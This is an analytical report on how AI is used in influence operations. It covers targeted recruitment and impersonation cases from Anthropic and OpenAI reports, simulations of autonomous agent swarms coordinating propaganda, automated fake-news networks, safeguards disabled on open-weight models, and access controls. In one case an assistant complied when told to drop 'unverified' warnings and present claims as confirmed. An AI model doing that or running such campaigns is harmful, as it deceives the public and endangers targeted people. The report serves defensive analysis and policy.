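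The saving is modest because AI doesn't make it cheap to get people's attention. The cost per persuaded person is the combined cost of reaching and talking to someone, divided by the share of people who change their minds. If it costs $6 to get a voter into a conversation and 25 cents to run the model, and one voter in ten changes sides, each persuaded voter costs $62.50. Making the model free would save only $2.50 of that, while making it twice as persuasive would halve the total.

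These averages matter little when an operator has already chosen the target, such as a councillor whose vote decides whether a quarry opens. Agents are useful in that case because they can focus closely on one person for weeks, in that person's own language, without many employees having to know about it.

### Three operations against chosen targets

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three operations that applied parts of this chain to real people, but it does not show that any operation changed a target's decision.

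The most complete operation was a Chinese one aimed at Uyghurs, an ethnic minority from China's Xinjiang region, who had joined Syria's new army. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security ran it. Claude analysed messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and profiled people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It scored how approachable they were, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert to check the deception for mistakes. Over several days the operator, who knew no Arabic, tried to recruit people who might have access to the Uyghur units and offered to pay for reports on the units.

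The operator also picked out targets with relatives still in Xinjiang. Threatening those relatives would be coercion, and it would depend on the Chinese state's power over them, which no language model can supply. Anthropic does not report that anyone made such a threat or agreed to become an informant. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation.

The network linked to the People's Mojahedin, which impersonated a real activist on Telegram, relied on relationships he already had. Its members had their shared agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. They analysed 51,944 archived messages from the network's conversations with his contacts to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Because the conversations supplied material for more profiles, this case came closest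 of the three to a cycle in which profiling and manipulation feed each other. The deception seems to have worked, but whether it changed what anyone believed or did is unknown.

The third operation mainly targeted institutions. Anthropic links it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A single operator used Claude to compile files on prominent journalists, on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN human rights experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE. The material used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation.

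The Council listens to witnesses from a war because it believes they are independent, so testimony that one side has secretly written would mislead it even if every fact were accurate. Anthropic could not confirm that the speeches or the files reached their intended audiences.

### From volunteers to unwilling targets

The experiments probably overstate what an agent can do to an average stranger. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion measures the attitudes of people who were made to view the message, whereas a real target can ignore it. A wary target can also check the sender's identity, and one phone call to the engineer's supposed former colleague would end the quarry firm's scheme and might expose it.

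But the experiments measure the average effect on everyone who takes part, while an operator can pick the people most likely to give in and may need only one of them. An operation can therefore succeed even if the average effect is close to zero. If each of 100 possible informants has a 2% chance of agreeing, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

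The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also strangers who could offer only arguments. The operators in Anthropic's cases offered money or impersonated someone the targets already trusted. A team of agents can also try to influence the people around a target, or make it look to the target as if many people agree. An experiment with one chatbot doesn't measure these methods, so its results can't set an upper limit on what a team could achieve.

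Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a strong objection to the more alarming claims. If AI had superhuman powers of persuasion, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and there should be signs of it working, but he finds none. Some US campaigns have begun using AI text messages to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The lack of visible results is fairly good evidence against large effects on whole electorates, because polls and election results would probably reveal them. It is much weaker evidence about a few chosen people, because polls don't track one activist's Telegram contacts, and a soldier's friend who has started selling information has every reason to hide it.

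## Making a few operators look like many people

A crowd can give people the same reasons as a single persuasive speaker, but it also gives them evidence about what others think. One operator can fake that evidence with a network of fake personas. In simulations, AI agents can already coordinate such a network without human help, but it is much less clear how often anyone uses them this way on real platforms.

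### Why agreement changes minds

Suppose a woman who lives near the proposed quarry thinks there is a 50% chance that her well will be safe. She then reads five online comments, apparently from five different people, saying the wells will be fine. If each person is right about such things 60% of the time, and they formed their opinions independently, each comment multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five comments multiply the odds by about 7.6, which takes her from 50% to 88%. Her reasoning is sound, but it assumes that five people wrote the comments. If the quarry firm wrote all five, and would have written them whether or not the wells were safe, they aren't evidence either way and she should still be at 50%.

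Five short opinions give a reader much less to judge on the merits than a single long argument would. Their weight depends on who wrote them, and she has no easy way to find that out.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues write that the average of many people's guesses can beat an expert's, the "wisdom of crowds", but only if the guesses are independent. They expect swarms to plant one story in several unconnected communities, so that agreement seems to cross political divides, and to like each other's posts to make the story look popular. Real users may then pass it on. The article also asserts that people follow their peers' opinions more than the evidence, a claim it takes from earlier research and doesn't test.

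People also go along with a group to avoid standing out. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing actors unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. The participants repeated that answer about a third of the time, but much less often if even one actor dissented. Operators of a persona network would find it hard to create unanimity on a large platform, where some real person usually objects, but easier in a village group chat with thirty members.

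In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song and colleagues had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. Those who talked with several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. This suggests that the same arguments are more persuasive when they come from more agents. But the participants had agreed to a discussion, whereas someone reading a social media feed can scroll past.

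A network might also be able to offer more facts than a single disguised agent can. Twenty personas posting about two claims each would together make as many claims as the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and none of them would look odd. It is unclear whether this would be as persuasive, because participants in those experiments talked to one persuader at a time.

A false crowd can affect decisions without changing what anyone believes about the issue. A councillor who dislikes a proposed quarry may still vote for it because residents seem to want it. Schroeder and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on Africa, warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who treat social media as a measure of public opinion could misjudge a whole country in the same way. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025,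 compared with 74% worldwide, but they include many of the journalists, civil servants and religious leaders whom others listen to. A story that starts with fake accounts can therefore reach people offline through radio and conversation, and by then any sign that the accounts were fake may be gone. Low internet use also limits the threat, since most people never see the accounts directly.

Harassment can also work without persuading anyone. The *Science* article describes thousands of personas abusing one journalist or dissident, adapting to the target's replies and appearing spontaneous. The target may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the personas are fake.

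The biggest obstacle to faking a crowd is getting people to see it. During the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm", 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this campaign as an example of the limits on cost and speed that AI could remove. Yet cheaper posts would not have helped much if the same 1% of users had seen them. To reach more people, agents would need to join other people's existing conversations, which is one reason adaptation matters in the definition of a swarm.

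### What separates a swarm from other networks

The *Science* article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. They keep persistent identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses.
4. They need minimal human oversight.
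5. They can work across platforms.

The October paper, by a mostly different group of authors, loosens this definition. It drops the condition that a swarm work across platforms and requires only "some degree of operational autonomy". It also treats the properties as matters of degree, and states that neither size nor AI-written text makes a network a swarm.

The paper then sorts AI-enabled operations into four levels, which are easiest to tell apart by how they react to something unexpected. Suppose the quarry firm runs forty accounts, and a resident writes that blasting at an earlier quarry turned her water brown.

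| Kind of operation | How the firm's accounts react |
| --- | --- |
| Scripted bots (older than the four levels) | They go on posting the same slogan about jobs |
| Level 1: AI-assisted writing | An employee has a model draft ten replies and posts the best one |
| Level 2: coordinated personas | An employee decides that the "retired teacher" and the "young father" should answer, and a model writes in each voice |
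| Level 3: adaptive campaign | The agents notice that wells draw more replies than jobs. One asks the resident sympathetic questions while another cites a water study |
| Level 4: goal-revising swarm | The agents conclude that residents won't change their minds, and start discouraging them from attending the council meeting |

The Kenyan operator who wrote political tweets with Claude was on the first level. In Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, OpenAI says that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create fake journalists. That operation belongs on the first or second level, depending on how the operatives managed the fake journalists afterwards.

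The paper calls only the fourth level a swarm and describes it as speculative, but a third-level campaign also seems to meet its definition of a swarm. Saying that nobody has yet found a swarm could therefore mean that nobody has found a fourth-level campaign, or that nobody has found a campaign at either level.

The levels are also hard to tell apart from outside, because they differ in how often the firm's employees step in, and neither the platform nor the reader can see that. The "retired teacher" may post the same reply whether an employee or an agent chose it.

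Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first, including "cyborg" propaganda, in which AI writes many versions of a message and real influencers, activists or ordinary supporters post them from their own accounts. The posts look spontaneous even though they are coordinated. Models perform unevenly in many African languages, so in countries such as Mali, local people could also supply the language skills and cultural knowledge that models lack. This weakness gives speakers of those languages little protection, because it also makes automated moderation less effective.

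### Agents that organise themselves

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate a campaign without a person directing them. The study, led by the University of Southern California and the University of Naples and presented at The Web Conference 2026, simulated a platform like X with 50 agents. Ten were campaigners told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

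In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw a selection of posts and could write, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers ran each of three conditions three times. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a strategy session every five rounds. Each campaigner reviewed recent results and proposed three ideas, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a ranked list of five.

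| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
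| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents worked together almost as well when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Some agents explained that they re-shared a post because several teammates already had, copying each other's successes without discussion. If this holds more generally, an operator wouldn't need a sophisticated command system, and investigators who look for one might find nothing.

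That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper states that the campaigners received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but its appendix says the second condition's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the list of names, so the improvement may have come partly from those instructions. Most of the clustering also appeared in the first condition, before the agents knew their teammates. A campaigner that re-shared other accounts at random would pick a fellow campaigner only about 18% of the time (nine of the other 49 accounts), but the study measured 82%. A shared goal and a shared hashtag seem to explain most of the clustering.

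The researchers acknowledge that the simulation was small, used only one model and had few repetitions. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later ran it with 500 agents and got consistent results. In the same article, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says automated campaigns are "already technically possible" but notes that the study was only a simulation.

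The study is much better evidence about the campaigners than about their audience. A real operator would use language-model agents, so the simulation tests fairly directly how well they can coordinate. But a language model also simulated the audience. More than 80% of the simulated users who shared the campaign's politics adopted its hashtag after seeing about ten or fewer campaign posts containing it. Real supporters might find ten near-identical posts tiresome. Even in the simulation, better coordination brought more re-shares but not a more varied audience, and using the hashtag didn't necessarily mean agreeing with the campaign.

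### Moving beliefs in a simulated population

*IO Factory*, the August 2026 simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, goes further by giving each simulated citizen beliefs, scored from 0 to 10, that posts can change. Its campaigns pass through ten phases. The campaign accounts first study the population, then prepare stories, establish themselves on the platform, start posting and amplify their posts. The manager can send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

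The researchers tested two campaigns, one meant to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other meant to lower trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times with 10,000 citizens and 1,000 campaign accounts. Compared with the matched runs, the campaigns shifted average trust in Russia by 0.130 points, support for eating insects by 0.132 and trust in institutions by 0.336, all in the intended direction. About half of the citizens had some interaction involving a campaign account.

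All three shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this shows only that the simulator produces them reliably. The rule that changes a citizen's belief after a post explains why:

Change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × citizen's weight × repetition × topic rate × direction × confidence

A language model judges the post's persuasiveness and direction, and rates its own confidence in that judgement. The repetition term usually shrinks when a citizen sees the same post again. The researchers choose the topic rate, a number that sets how easily beliefs on that topic move.

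For example, a post might have a persuasiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8, and come from a source that the citizen trusts at 0.4. With a topic rate of 0.1 and the remaining terms at 1, the citizen's belief moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.016 points. A topic rate of 0.2 would double the movement to 0.032. The total shift therefore depends heavily on a number that the researchers chose, and they leave checking it against real people to later work.

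The direction of the shift was also nearly inevitable, because the rule moves beliefs towards whatever a relevant post supports, and each campaign added 1,000 accounts that all pushed the same way. The rule does not account for citizens who react against propaganda or work out that the accounts are coordinated, although low trust in a source does weaken the effect of its posts.

The simulated campaigns also had a very high ratio of fake accounts, one for every ten citizens. At that ratio, a campaign on a platform with ten million users would need a million accounts. The largest run had 100,000 citizens and 10,000 campaign accounts, but it tested only whether the software could handle that many, not how far a campaign of that size would move beliefs.

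The simulation is more useful for showing how signs of a campaign can mislead investigators. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, yet citizens wrote nearly three times as many posts about Russia. An investigator who measured success by the number of posts would have rated the two efforts very differently. The same could be true on a real platform, where researchers could check it.

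### Campaigns on real platforms

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used agents to run influence campaigns on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. According to the article, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the groups built hundreds of agents from downloaded Chinese open-weight models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work.

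Officials traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026.

This evidence is suggestive but hard to check. The officials spoke anonymously, and the people who described the campaigns called them crude. The number of followers shows that the accounts looked plausible enough to follow, but not how many followers read the posts or changed their minds. Some followers could also have been fake.

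In an August 2026 report, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described a "technically significant development" in how malicious operators were experimenting with AI. It said AI was now part of automated systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with little human intervention, and it identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI. Meta's assessment is useful evidence because the company can see the accounts on its platforms, but it didn't publish details that would let others judge how autonomous those campaigns were.

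IntelEye, one of the two Israeli companies, disputes what its agents were for. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware firm that the United States has blacklisted, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US security official said that its agents created thousands of accounts, replied to posts about Israel's forthcoming election, and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns and was testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in order to improve detection. He said that the company bought 10,000 existing accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and gave them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which commented on posts to attract engagement but had little success.

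Posting on both sides fits Sellek's explanation, since testers would have no reason to favour a candidate. It would also fit an attempt to inflame an argument, or to make the accounts look established before using them for something else. Even if the purpose was defensive, Sellek says the agents ran about 1,000 false identities on real platforms shortly before an election, and the people whose posts they commented on had not agreed to take part in a test.

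The Malaysian election platform in Anthropic's report was similar in size, with about 1,000 accounts, and its makers also presented it as defensive. The number of accounts is weak evidence of whether it was a swarm. Ten agents could meet the definition if they remember their conversations and change tactics together, while one employee with a scheduling program could have a thousand accounts repeat the same message.

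### Do the sources disagree?

The October paper found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, which seems to contradict the officials who told the *New York Times* that agents had handled every stage of a campaign. Most of the disagreement is about definitions and standards of proof.

A campaign would be highly automated but not fully autonomous if an agent handled every stage while a person still set the goal, checked results each morning and changed the instructions. "At scale" is vague, because a thousand working accounts are a lot for a small company to run but very few on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Anonymous officials' descriptions may well be accurate, but they aren't clear evidence because nobody else can examine the accounts or the instructions behind them.

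The Iranian campaign had at least some properties of a swarm as defined in *Science*. Its accounts had distinct identities, coordinated their messages, worked on several platforms and reportedly needed little human involvement. It is less clear from the officials' description whether the agents remembered earlier exchanges or changed their approach when people responded. If they did both, the campaign was on the third level and would count as a swarm under the looser October definition; otherwise, it was a heavily automated persona network.

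The USC study is compatible with either account, because it shows that agents can coordinate without supervision in a simulation, while the October paper is about whether anyone has done this in a large real campaign. The warnings in the *Science* article are also conditional, and its lead author also led the October paper.

Some disagreements are about facts. The US official says that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts, while Sellek says the company bought them and that only about 1,000 worked. If Sellek is right, people rather than agents handled the first stage of that campaign, which is the stage platforms try hardest to prevent. How often people intervened in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns is also a factual question. The operators' own records would best answer it, but no AI company has a copy because the operators ran open-weight models on their own machines.

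## Producing false articles, documents and news sites cheaply

Fake accounts are more convincing when they have something to link to, such as a news report, an official letter or a study from an institute. A language model can write any of these in minutes and in many languages. A short program that repeatedly sends the same instructions to one model can do most of this work without an agent team. Finding readers is much harder, and the documented operations that spread furthest were not the ones that produced the most content.

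### False, disguised and slanted content

"Fake news" can mean false, disguised or slanted content. False content misstates the facts, like the quarry firm's article about a water study that never took place. Disguised content hides who is behind it but may be entirely accurate. For example, the firm could secretly own a local news site that prints correct figures on quarry jobs. Slanted content selects different facts for different audiences. If the firm has promised the town a playground, it can tell hauliers about the work on one site and parents about the playground on another, without mentioning the dust on either.

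The makers of the Malaysian election platform ran a news site called Malaysia Pulse. According to Anthropic, they took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, removed any mention of the state source and presented them as independent Malaysian reporting. If such an article is accurate, fact-checkers have nothing to refute, but it can still mislead readers about whose interests it serves.

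A forged document can be more useful to an operator than a fake article, because real journalists may report on the document. The operator behind the pro-Russian radio scripts in the Central African Republic also forged communications from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, using original design files.

### The production chain

Mass-producing articles usually takes five steps. A script, a program that follows the same instructions every time, can handle the routine version of each.

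| Step | What a script and one model can do | What might need agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather | Download the day's articles from chosen newspapers | Find out what one town is worried about |
| Rewrite | Give each article a chosen slant | Keep an invented story consistent with real events as they unfold |
| Translate | Produce each article in 20 languages | Check local names and idioms against local sources |
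| Illustrate | Write a description for an image model | Compare a forged letter with genuine ones |
| Publish | Post to a list of sites on a timetable | Correspond with editors and answer awkward questions |

Agents are useful for the tasks in the last column because each action depends on what the previous one turned up. Few of these tasks need several agents at once. The main exception is gathering information, since agents can search a town's council minutes, newspapers and forums in parallel. Writing a single false story is poorly suited to being split among agents. An operator who wants thousands of routine articles has little reason to pay for a team's extra tokens.

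### Two automated newsrooms

The largest network of fake news sites in Anthropic's report belonged to a French digital advertising agency, which registered the domains for about 70 sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Its software used Claude to rewrite real journalists' articles or write new ones, always in the same format, and the agency published them under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

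Much of this material was slanted. The agency rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, or moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Its political position changed from site to site, which suggests it worked for paying clients. Anthropic saw signs that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could not confirm who the clients were.

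Automation made the network cheap to run, but it also made it easy to notice, because seventy independent newsrooms would not publish nearly the same article at almost the same time. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other, with only the tone adjusted for each region.

Few real people seem to have read any of it. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the sites were publishing by September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December onwards, so they had almost three months, if not longer, to attract readers. The network's most shared page covered the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its early followers included fake personas linked to that country, so even this popularity may not have been real.

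The Bangladeshi operation was smaller and simpler. One person in the rural district of Gaibandha wrote a program that prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the stories into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead. The operator also planned a continuous cycle of livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

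These plainly false stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy and wanted them simple, "so even village people understand". Video suits such an audience much better than a website, and one person could hardly have produced so much of it by hand. Anthropic couldn't identify all the channels that carried the material, so it may have missed some of the audience.

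Both operations fit the middle column of the table. Their operators made the important decisions when they wrote the programs, which then repeated the same steps.

### State-media desks

People who supply Russian state media find an audience much more easily. Anthropic closed four accounts whose users used Claude as a sub-editor for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated them, so one claim seemed to have several independent sources.

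The same editor promoted invented, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel presented as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television.

In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude had marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A human sub-editor might also have complied, but some would have objected or told someone outside the organisation.

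Anthropic believes that Claude let one staff member do work that would normally take an editorial team, though it gives no figures for output before and after. It matched some of Claude's text to published material, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. The broadcast would have had the same viewers if a person had written the captions, so in that case AI only saved labour.

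### A copied institute and invented journalists

Copying articles is even cheaper than having a model write them. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the Burke Institute's website, and 34 were copies. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science. The site also claimed that its experts included famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. At least three of the people it listed were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of the three had heard of the institute.

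The copied research made the site look scholarly, and the operators used this to promote a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favorably. Their own writing was less convincing. An article on Germany referred to the alliance of parties that Germans call the traffic-light coalition as "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the text had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic language. A current language model would probably have avoided the mistake, which suggests that the operators didn't use AI everywhere it could have helped.

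The posts that ChatGPT wrote to promote the institute typically got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, but about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each is still a modest audience for such an elaborate front.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two more operations. In the Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under those names to real publications. They placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). That is about six a month, which one human writer could easily produce.

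*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. AI may have mattered more here for the quality of the writing than the quantity, since an editor is more likely to accept fluent work from a supposed American freelancer. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that is weak evidence of how many of them read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

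### Dark Clark

The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", targeted several Latin American countries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It is named after "Mia Clark", a fake persona the operators used to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The centre paid salaries to real researchers in the region, and OpenAI believes that they worked in good faith without knowing that their employers were Russian.

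Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles by the centre, many of them original research. The unwitting employees appear to have produced most of the original content. A rule requiring labels on AI-written text would not have covered this disguised content, because people wrote it.

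The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the level for material that prominent people amplify. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting.

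The centre's articles probably did not earn that rating. The best evidence of reach comes from another part of the operation. Lautman writes that the operators posed as education officials in emails to Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Moscow has long used Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era, to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent back photographs. Peruvian and Polish media then ran stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

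OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared. The claim that the schools took part relies more on the operators' own reports, and OpenAI found that some of those reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events that had happened without the operators' involvement. The operators had good reason to exaggerate because the reports went to their superior.

The operators also had ChatGPT write forged documents, which they passed off as leaks, and the scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online and, according to Antoniuk, a part of it spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined it and officials issued denials. AI therefore contributed to Dark Clark's success, although its ability to produce text in bulk mattered little.

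### Does more output bring more influence?

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns change public opinion remains uncertain. The cases support both points. They also suggest that quality and quantity have different effects, because the fake journalists needed good articles, while the French agency mostly needed a large number of them.

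Publishing more articles may achieve little on its own. Suppose people in the quarry town read 10,000 local news articles a week between them, and the firm's site gets 2% of those readings, or 200. If the firm publishes ten articles a week, each is read 20 times on average. If it publishes 1,000 and its share stays at 2%, the total is still 200 readings, an average of 0.2 per article.

More articles can increase the firm's share if they cover subjects that nobody else does or appear in languages that its rivals neglect. But the French network published in about 20 languages and still got little engagement. Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the content in front of people in a credible way.

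An operation with 8,913 articles was rated Category Two on the Breakout Scale, while one with a few forgeries and school events was rated Category Five. This is strong evidence that volume alone isn't enough to spread material widely. It isn't a fair test of how much AI helps, because different companies rated the two operations, the French agency and the Russian operators had different aims, and Anthropic cut off the French network's access to Claude. The scale also measures how far material spread, not how many people it persuaded.

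In Peru, sending emails in the name of an education office worked because it produced real events, which gave journalists something to report. Such emails cost almost nothing to send, so money was not the main difference there either. OpenAI was struck by how closely its two October cases resembled complex operations from before AI.

### Three ways that cheap content could still matter

The Russian state-media desks show that an operator who already has an audience, unlike the French agency, can use cheap content at once. For a broadcaster with a million viewers, savings on writing make it possible to serve more countries with the same staff. Operators can also pay for reach. In Iran, dozens of activists in a project called Manjanegh ("Catapult") repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to those services, then promoted it with paid campaigns on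 more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic rated that group of operations Category Three. The cost argument is therefore most convincing for governments that control media, although they could also have hired writers most easily.

Cheap production also lets an operator afford many failed campaigns. If one campaign in 50 reaches a real audience and each costs $20,000, a success costs $1 million on average. If AI reduces the cost of a campaign to $1,000, that average falls to $50,000. An operator who could never have afforded 50 attempts might now make them.

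This argument assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If all 50 campaigns fail because nobody visits unknown websites, 50 more will probably fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts also leave traces. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator, who had already used 29 accounts, to come back, and has built detection methods around their habits.

Commercial operators may keep running influence operations even if they persuade nobody. OpenAI (2025) found that an operation it had reported on the year before was active again. It was promoting a brand called Newstop Africa, partly by mentioning it alongside legitimate news outlets. It also produced advertisements for what looked like Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites, which is consistent with a firm that runs influence operations for hire. Clients pay such a firm but may have no good way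 of checking whether anybody was persuaded, so the firm can impress them with the number of articles it published.

Publishing many articles might also influence search engines and AI assistants, even when it doesn't persuade people. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites in search rankings, and each linked to several others on the same site. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, created by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports without named authors in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

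An AI assistant that searches the web could find one of these reports and repeat its claims in a neutral tone. The user might never visit the site or notice that its reports have no authors, so a low visitor count would be a poor measure of the site's influence. The method should work best on obscure questions, where a hundred reports could be most of what the assistant finds, and worst on subjects that thousands of real journalists have covered.

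Orr Bueno describes an attempt but does not report a measured effect. Researchers could measure the effect by asking several assistants the same questions with and without access to the institute's site and comparing the answers.

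## Controlling who may use capable models, and for what

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can decide who uses it and on what terms. The rules and checks the company applies are called access control. These controls work best against operators who need a better model than the ones anyone can download, but much surveillance, manipulation and deceptive content doesn't require one.

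### From structured access to identity checks

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use their models without giving out copies, because a developer that publishes a model loses control of it. The aim was to keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely available while preserving safe uses. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. A cloud service makes modification hard because customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the parameters. In a short post, *Sharing powerful AI models*, Shevlane called OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3 a good early example.

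The customers of such a service can still be anonymous. Banks have long had to carry out "know your customer" checks, mainly to hinder money laundering, and AI providers have begun to ask for identity documents or company details in the same way. A check gives investigators a name and makes it harder for a banned customer to return, though it doesn't reveal what the customer intends to do. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator, who went through 29 accounts, would have found that much harder if each had required a passport.

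| Control | Misuse it could hinder | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised service instead of downloads | All three, if the operator needs a model that good | The provider can see their data, change the model or cut them off |
| Identity checks | All three, mainly by operators who fear being traced or keep returning after bans | Delay, and danger for people who need to stay anonymous |
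| Country restrictions | Surveillance and influence operations by particular states | Everyone else in the country loses access too |
| Usage policies | All three, if the request reveals the purpose | The model may refuse similar legitimate work, such as tracing the owner of a shell company |
| Limits on parallel agents or tools | Mostly surveillance, which needs a lot of searching | Large research projects take longer |
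| Wider access for vetted users | Whatever the provider withholds from ordinary accounts | Paperwork, and exclusion of people with no institution behind them |

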